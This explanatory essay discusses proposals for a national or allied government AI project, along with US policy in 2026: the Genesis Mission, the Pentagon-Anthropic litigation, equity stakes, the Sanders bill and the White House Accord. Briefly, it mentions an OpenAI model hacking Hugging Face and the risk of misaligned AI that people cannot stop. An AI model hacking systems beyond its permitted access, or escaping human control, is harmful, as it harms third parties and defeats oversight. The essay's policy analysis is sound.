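# A national AI project: domestic or international, and how it would be controlled

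## What a government AI project would be and who could take part

A government AI project is a proposed state programme to build the most capable AI systems, either replacing the private companies that now build them or working with them. Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some would limit the project to one country, nearly always the United States. Others would admit allies, or any state willing to sign a treaty. Some existing government AI programmes have other aims. The American Genesis Mission, for example, applies AI to scientific research through national laboratories, universities and companies, and is not an attempt to train a larger chatbot, as Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) points out.

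### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers create it in a training run, during which many chips process a vast amount of data over weeks or months and adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Training requires chips, electricity, skilled staff and data.

Most of the money goes to chips and electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The largest data centre on its list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has computing capacity ("compute") equal to about 700,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The site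 cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a single training run can now draw over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

Developers cannot get round this by training for longer on fewer chips. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. A government would also need to budget for much more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research compute on experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release.

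It is hard to say how short, because projections quickly go out of date. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) started with a cost of $480 million for a leading training run in 2025 and applied the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which gives $6.6 billion by 2028. They used the same method to project that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle is already above $20.6 billion, but it includes the site's whole capital cost, while the projection covers only chips, servers and networking.

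Money and chips do not guarantee a frontier model either. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of both but still appeared to struggle, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Data is less of an obstacle, since most of what developers need is on the public internet, but material that experts label or write for them is expensive.

All that spending produces a set of files, the model's weights. Copying them costs next to nothing compared with producing them, so a spy who steals them avoids paying for the data centre, the failed experiments and the salaries. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to create it. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, found that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for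 a Centralized AGI Project*.

A partner country wants the weights for a different reason. If it only buys access to a model, the supplier can degrade the service, restrict it or switch it off. The supplier can't switch off a copy in the country's own data centre, but the country would still depend on the project for the next model.

### Two separate choices

Anyone designing such a project has to choose a degree of state control and a membership. Public debate often treats these as one decision.

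Government control of AI development ranges from regulation to a centralised project. Under regulation, companies own their models and decide what to build, while the government sets conditions. The United States is somewhere near this end of the range, though its approach is less orderly than the word "regulation" suggests. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), officials gave OpenAI and Anthropic the go-ahead before the wide release of their latest models, under an approach that has included export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. In a public-private partnership, the state also becomes a funder, customer or part-owner, and companies still do much of the work. A centralised project is a single project under government direction that replaces competing frontier developers in the participating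 countries.

Ownership is a poor guide to where a country stands on this scale. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that it matters more who holds the systems, who controls releases and who has the final say, and that a government can gain much of this control long before it seizes a company. A project can also move along the scale after it starts. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list nationalisation, a new government laboratory and a partnership with firms as ways to start an American project, and note that a partnership could later become full nationalisation.

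Membership could take four main forms. In a national project, one state keeps everything. In an allied project, several friendly governments share oversight, usually with the United States as the largest member. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a detailed version of an allied project, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. In this version, the United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have meaningful influence over a small number of decisions.

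A project could also leave the United States out. Abecassis and colleagues want one for "bridge powers", their name for middle powers, which have real AI resources but cannot reach the frontier alone. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* proposes a similar "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker that governments set up to compete with Boeing. Middle powers have far fewer chips than the United States. Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, Abecassis and colleagues counted 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. New Carlisle alone now has nearly nine times as many as those other G7 countries had then. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever methods can make up for some of the shortfall and that Europe is building more capacity. That may be true, but they also concede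 that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a lower target. It argues that middle powers cannot match the United States and China across the whole industry, from chips to applications, and should not try to cut themselves off from useful partners.

The widest membership is a global project, open to all states, rivals included.

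Control and membership can vary independently: even when the United States acts alone, the government's degree of control can differ greatly. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which Washington moves all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, instead want a large, open, civilian American programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings, which would pay for research, education, shared data and power stations across the country.

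The same is true of global proposals. One from 2023, described below, would allow only one laboratory in the world to work on advanced AI. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a worldwide plan in which humanity delays AI that is smarter than humans in every way until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This plan would involve international participation on a very large scale but no central project.

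Keeping the choices separate also makes the arguments easier to judge. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers only three possible builders of advanced AI: big technology companies, national governments or a US-led allied project. He ranks the national project as probably the most secure, followed by the allied project and then the corporate one. He thinks the allied project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy because several elected governments would be accountable for it. On this reasoning, security comes from state control, through vetting and guarded buildings, while legitimacy comes from membership. Adding members reduces security somewhat. Belfield proposes an allied public-private partnership to get a reasonable amount of both.

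The choices constrain each other in one case. A government that only regulates private laboratories has no project for its allies to join. It can offer them chips, access to models or a say over common rules, but not a share in the weights, which belong to the laboratories.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments founded after the Second World War because none of them could afford to compete with the superpowers alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, with medicine in mind. He argued that some problems are too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough to interest the large companies. He restated this argument in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* in October 2023, by which time he had extended it to safety. The European research network CLAIRE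 has used the phrase since 2018, and in *CERN for AI* it asks for large publicly owned computing infrastructure and advanced research. The label is now used loosely enough that people dispute it. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science Business, complains that the European Union's own initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

The early versions would have added a public laboratory alongside private ones. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) instead proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute and require cloud companies to block them. Hausenloy et al. suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations; training Grok 4 took about 500 times that. The consortium's researchers would start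 with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and move to more capable models only if they succeeded. All members would share the benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. The ban uses compute as a measure of capability, but better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so the limit would have to fall over time. Putting safety research in one place could slow it down. Open membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they would let many states join the ban but restrict the most sensitive research to a few people. The largest gap is that they don't address whether governments could agree to the proposal, because without the ban MAGIC would be one more laboratory in a race.

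In *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He presented this mainly as a forecast rather than a recommendation. As AI grew more powerful, he expected officials to see it as a weapon, discover how easily China could steal it, and refuse to leave a chief executive in command of it. Leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government would probably form a joint venture with cloud companies and AI laboratories, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise them outright.

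His plan for other countries had two tiers. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help develop the technology. A much larger group, including non-democracies, would get its peaceful benefits in return for staying out of the race. At the end of 2026, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. Officials are involved in model releases to a degree that few people expected in 2024, but the laboratories remain separate companies and compete hard.

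In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, referring to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. The proposal came first among the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, and all 12 members voted for the report. The Commission set a higher bar for AGI than most authors do, defining it as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

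The recommendation's two specific measures are more modest than the name suggests. One would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The other would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Defense Department's ordering system, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Both would leave the companies intact and competing with each other. On the scale of control, this is a partnership with a large amount of public funding. The recommendation includes no role for allies.

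### What a designer has to settle

A government AI project would need funding, whoever takes part. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or $100 billion in today's terms. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for an AI project. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion.

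Contributors will want a say in decisions. Forethought proposes keeping the list of shared decisions short so that the work does not stall. Aschenbrenner, who focused mostly on command within the United States, suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Controlling the model weights is a harder problem, because a member's vote is worth little if another state physically holds them. A project could license its models to members, run them centrally and sell access, or publish them. The state hosting the data centres could also seize them, whatever the treaty says. Aschenbrenner wanted the data centres in the United States, while Hausenloy and colleagues preferred a neutral country, such as Singapore.

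Finally, someone must be able to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse the next training run, and emergency pauses that ordinary staff could trigger. MAGIC would stop by default whenever its researchers could not show that a model was safe. Barnett and Scher, who think an American race to build AI far beyond human ability is too dangerous to endorse, ask how such a project would recognise that its strategy had become too risky. In a joint project, a member with its own copy of the weights and enough chips can also carry on after the others have voted to stop.

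## What governments run today and how they could take control of private AI labs

No government is known to run a project of the kind described above. The closest thing in the United States, at least in its rhetoric, is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. It gives the government laboratories, supercomputers and partners, but no control over the companies that build frontier models. Washington would have to use other powers to get that control, and it tried several of them in 2026.

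### The Genesis Mission

Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's official text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that the mission is to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The mission does not build AGI, which is what a "Manhattan Project" suggests to people who follow AI, and the models the order calls for are specific to scientific fields.

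The Department of Energy now describes the work as "Super Intelligence for science", but the goal is the same. Trump insists on "super intelligence" as the name for artificial intelligence in general (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The energy secretary runs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Its main part, the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to connect the Department's supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. An agent could then propose an experiment, a robotic laboratory could carry it out, and the results could go back into the model. Trump gave the Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems to tackle this way and 270 days to try to show the platform working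 on one of them.

The order sets no budget. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal authority, so the full plan depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. The Department has announced modest sums. One call for proposals offered $293 million. The largest single award is $60 million over three years for a project at Idaho National Laboratory that uses AI to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). By comparison, Chessen and Martell estimated the Manhattan Project at $100 billion a year in today's terms.

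Companies have promised far more than that call offered, though not in cash. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million. The others include Anthropic and Google. A credit lets researchers use a company's machines or models up to a stated value, but may cost the company much less than that to supply. Even at face value, the $2.4 billion is about 7 percent of what the New Carlisle data centre cost.

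The Department selected most of its first projects in July 2026. In October it added 12 larger "Phase II" awards, worth a combined $159 million, and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297. The projects listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) show the kind of work involved. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer replica of a fusion device so that engineers can simulate its operation. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

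Companies also take part in the projects. Applicants for large team grants needed a private partner, and Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 team awards. So the mission has made the government a better customer and research partner of the AI industry. It may also give officials skills and secure facilities that a centralised project would need. But OpenAI can let the Department use its models without giving it any say over the next model.

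#### Japan's place in it

The order's only sentence on foreign collaboration tells the president's science adviser to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Other clauses require strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification rules and export controls. None of these clauses offers a foreign government a part in running the mission.

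Japan became the first international partner on June 4, 2026. Under the plan in the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, each country will invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing, biotechnology and particle physics. The teams will share computing, including the Department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

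The US government makes the decisions about the mission. The energy secretary sets its priorities and the science adviser gives overall direction, and the order does not require either of them to consult an ally. Japan has gained a place in eleven research teams, which is worth having, but it has no vote on the mission's decisions. Its five-year contribution is also small by the standards of frontier AI, at about what Abecassis and colleagues estimated for one leading training run in 2025. No country besides Japan appears to have joined by early December 2026.

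### Contracts and compulsory orders

The mildest way for a government to influence a private lab is to buy from it. This requires no new law, and the government can ask for special versions, secure hosting or a promise about permitted uses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But a company can refuse the terms, and a contract to use a model gives the government no say over what the company trains next or whom else it serves.

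Under the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, the president can in many cases require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act is the legal basis for the "DX rating" that the US-China Commission recommended for AI.

Priority-rated orders would work best for getting a government project its supplies. Chips, transformers and cloud computing are standard products, and the government's difficulty would be waiting behind other buyers. With these orders, a project could get its chips before Microsoft or Meta, though it would still have to pay for them.

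They would work less well on the labs themselves. An order for a product does not give the government shares, board seats or the right to choose the next training run. If officials demanded a copy of the weights, a lab could answer that it has only ever sold access to the model. If they demanded a version without its safety restrictions, it could say that no such product exists. It is unsettled whether the Act covers such demands. Congress also has to renew the Act periodically, so a project that depended on it would need continuing political support.

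In October 2023 President Biden also used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Such reporting does not give officials control over the labs, but a government would need to know about a training run before it could take it over.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used harsher means than contract negotiation to press Anthropic to lift limits on its model, Claude. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),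 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that language, and it refused on February 26.

The government went well beyond ending a contract. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

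That last ban mattered most for control. A $200 million contract is a small sum for a frontier lab, but Amazon, which runs the New Carlisle data centre for Anthropic, also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the ban could have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A government that can cut a lab off from its data centres can stop it from training anything, even if the government owns no shares in the lab.

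Officials were inconsistent about Anthropic. SiliconANGLE reports that shortly before the ban, they had indicated they might declare the company essential to national security.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin's order of March 26, 2026, restored the situation that existed before the ban. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

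On August 27 Lin issued a permanent ruling for Anthropic. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, Lin found that the government had violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech, its Fifth Amendment right to due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets standards for how agencies make decisions. Lin called the government's evidence "slim" and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Law&Crime reports that Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

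The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. On September 25, two of three judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Before using that law, the head of an agency must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier must also get notice and a chance to respond, though in urgent cases these can come after the exclusion.

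The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on its users or to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, found that this definition covered Anthropic because the company builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

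The courts judged different designations because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, and both rulings leave the Pentagon free to drop Claude. The rulings conflict mainly over the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing a critic, while Katsas found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

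The appeals ruling could affect other labs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. This worry is fair because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A spectator's account of the California hearing, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), mentions language in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk merely for declining contract terms.

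Exclusion is a flawed way to take control of a lab because it deprives the government of the model it wanted. The threat of exclusion can make a lab change its terms, and a company that depended more on federal business might have given in. Anthropic did not, and the Pentagon ended up with less access to a frontier model than it had in January. Less than two weeks after the appeals ruling, Anthropic was listed as a contributor to the Genesis Mission.

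### Shares and outright ownership

A shareholder has a more durable position than a customer. The federal government already has stakes in Intel and US Steel, and in June 2026 Trump began talking about AI companies the same way, saying he wanted "almost a partnership with the American public". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) collects the reports from that summer. According to one, OpenAI offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

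If a company agrees to hand over shares, a court has little to block. The government's control then depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on their number. With 5 percent of the shares and ordinary voting rights, it could collect dividends, but other shareholders could outvote it on everything. The US Steel deal gave the president personal power to approve some of the company's major decisions. A similar right over training runs or releases would be far more useful to a government project than a larger passive holding.

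Techdirt's Mike Masnick doubts that the public would benefit. He thinks companies give up the stakes to avoid attack, and asks how the money would reach citizens and what would happen to them if AI valuations fell.

#### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has the most far-reaching plan before Congress. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. A commission of seven would manage the fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large firms with other businesses, such as Google and Meta, would have to split off their AI operations so that the fund could own half of those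 operations.

Buying such stakes would be very expensive. The Associated Press put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. At that valuation, half the company would cost about $875 billion, 25 times the cost of New Carlisle. The actual price would be higher, because shareholders usually demand a premium for control and the share price would jump once the plan became known.

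Sanders's bill would acquire shares in the companies without buying them, through a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, paid in shares. His office estimates that the fund holding those shares would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The claim that companies would "bear the losses" if values fell is less convincing. The Treasury would lose no money of its own, having paid nothing for the shares, but the value of the fund and its dividend would still fall.

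Nothing quite like a tax on this scale has been tried. It would need an act of Congress and would face an immediate legal challenge. Shareholders would argue that a tax of half a company violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders would answer that Congress has broad power to tax.

Owning half of each company would give the government only partial control. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The government could then block a decision, but it would need support from other directors to force one through. The companies would remain separate and could keep competing, so the result would be several half-public labs rather than a single project. Still, with half the votes, the government could promise its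 allies things that it could not promise as a customer, such as access to a model or advance warning of a training run.

#### Support and opposition

LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which favours the bill, reports that OpenAI's chief executive told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not 50 percent, and that Trump said he liked the idea too. It warns that a small stake on friendly terms could replace the control Sanders wants. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, praises Sanders's aims of democratic control and a public share of the profits, but reaches a "vastly different conclusion" about how to achieve them.

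In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, which he defines as full government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He argues that markets are how a society discovers which ideas work. Once the state is a co-owner, he argues, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they will decide politically. Thierer also fears for free speech, and would deal with the risks of AI through broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

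The objection that officials would choose winners is strong against partial ownership in particular. A government that owned half of OpenAI and none of a new competitor would profit from rules that kept the competitor out. The argument from discovery is weaker at the frontier, where few firms can afford to take part, but it still has some force because those firms try different things. Thierer's alternatives would do little for someone who wants a government project for security reasons, since a broad tax wouldn't stop a spy from copying a model's weights.

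#### Nationalisation

The government could also take over an entire company, though a president probably could not do this alone. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover of a lab, but the government would have to compensate the owners. For Anthropic, that could be roughly the full $1.75 trillion.

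The government might also get less than it paid for. It would acquire the weights and the code with the company, but the researchers could resign, and much of the computing hardware may belong to someone else. To keep training at New Carlisle, for example, the government would need Amazon's cooperation or would have to seize that site too. A voluntary merger of the kind Aschenbrenner expected would make such seizures unnecessary.

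### The White House Accord

While officials were fighting Anthropic in court and discussing stakes in its competitors, the administration's general policy became milder. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

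The accord followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each signer promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with staff who have enough authority to act on what they find. Each also promised to hire an independent auditor to check the controls, and to set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Those reports go to the company's own directors, so the accord does not in itself give the government a view inside. (How boards and audits might work in a state project is a later subject.)

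Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them it was unwise to put "so much faith in self-policing". According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but Trump said on the same day that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology.

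The original accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

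## One project or several competing ones

The White House Accord left the American AI companies separate and competing, but Washington could instead merge them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what a merger would change. They ask how many AGI projects the West should have, not which countries should belong to them. They call the piece a rough research note, and it relies on argument rather than measurement. For almost every benefit of a merger, they look for something that would reduce it.

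### What a merger would change

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Merging the Western companies into a single project would remove most of that pressure among them. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race each other and a government could slow separate companies down through regulation.

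Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Amodei has an interest in telling this story and gives no figures. The method also only works for practices that recruits hear about. But a single project would lose the effect, because its researchers would have no other frontier employer in the West.

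A merged project could also pool its members' chips, which might increase the American lead over China and so give the United States more time to slow down later, when the models become dangerous. But it is doubtful that the United States needs to pool chips for this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American developers split the American total equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. However, Abecassis and colleagues' count of known clusters in October 2025 gave a ratio of less than five to one, which would leave each developer with slightly less than China. The case for pooling is therefore weak on Parrack's estimate but reasonable on the older count.

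Some of the extra speed from a single project would be wasted. Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to be more bureaucratic and to try fewer ideas, and they think China might speed up in response. They add that a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to protect them and access to the government's best security. It would also be a richer target, so spies would probably try harder and start earlier. Exposure also depends partly on the number of staff and buildings, so a big enough project could be easier to break into than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means and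 a strong motive to attack a well-defended project.

Separate companies can also improve their security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its next model. The number also shows that a company whose model weights foreign spies would like to have had many weaknesses. The government could provide or require better protection without owning the companies.

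The effect on power is harder to offset. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose its mistakes or abuses. It would also work more closely with the government. There is only one president, as Hadshar and Davidson put it, who could give one project far more attention than each of five companies. In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize power.

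A single project would probably also leave everyone else with less access to advanced AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a competitor that sells a similar one. A monopoly doesn't face that risk, so it can hold models back, charge more for them or choose who gets them. This would matter much more with AGI than with today's chatbots, because people without access could fall far behind those who had it.

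### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against it

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the competing projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They have little confidence in this conclusion, but think nobody should be very confident of the opposite. They expect that a merger would probably intensify the race with China without making the United States much more likely to reach AGI first, and think regulation could deal with much of the race between companies.

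Their conclusion depends on how long safeguards would last. To limit its power, a single project could be required to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media, and could require it to disclose what its models can do. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would help, but that the project's leaders or the government could abandon them, since keeping them would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A private company that stopped selling its models, by contrast, would lose its customers to competitors.

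Recent American experience gives this claim some support. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order. Anthropic, on the other hand, had its own money and lawyers, so it could fight the Pentagon in court, which a division of a government project could not have done. It won one of its two cases.

But competition also depends on policy. A government can approve mergers, refuse licences or cut a company off from its data centres, and Anthropic did lose its other case. Competition doesn't protect every kind of safeguard either. It pushes companies to sell their models, because customers pay for them, but customers don't pay for safety tests on models used only internally. A law requiring those tests would be as easy to repeal with five companies as with one project. Hadshar and Davidson's claim therefore holds better for public access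 and independence from government than for safety rules.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think the question is pointless because the industry will end up with one developer anyway. They argue that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still make money. This argument is a little too simple, because competition would also push prices down and might leave the two developers less revenue to share, but a market can still have very few sellers without having only one.

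A leader could also pull away from everyone else by using its AI to do AI research. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell other developers the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Competitors would still be behind, but not hopelessly. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold gap in compute is about 17 months of progress, and less once algorithms are included.

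### If the main danger is losing control of AI

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at under 10 percent. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop a powerful system that did so. Hadshar and Davidson admit that a higher estimate could change their conclusion and that they have not modelled the trade-off. For example, if a merger cut the risk by a tenth, the risk would fall by one percentage point for someone who started at 10 percent and by five points for someone who started at 50. The larger reduction might justify a considerable loss of pluralism.

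Some doubt that merging competing AI projects would reduce the risk much. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explains why it might. When a leading developer's models approach a dangerous level, its safety researchers may need time to build and test safeguards. If a less careful competitor is close behind, the leader can take that time only by giving up its lead. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), presents this as one of two reasonable views and doesn't choose between them.

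This argument is stronger now than it was in 2024. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If progress speeds up, developers will have less time to notice a problem and agree on a pause.

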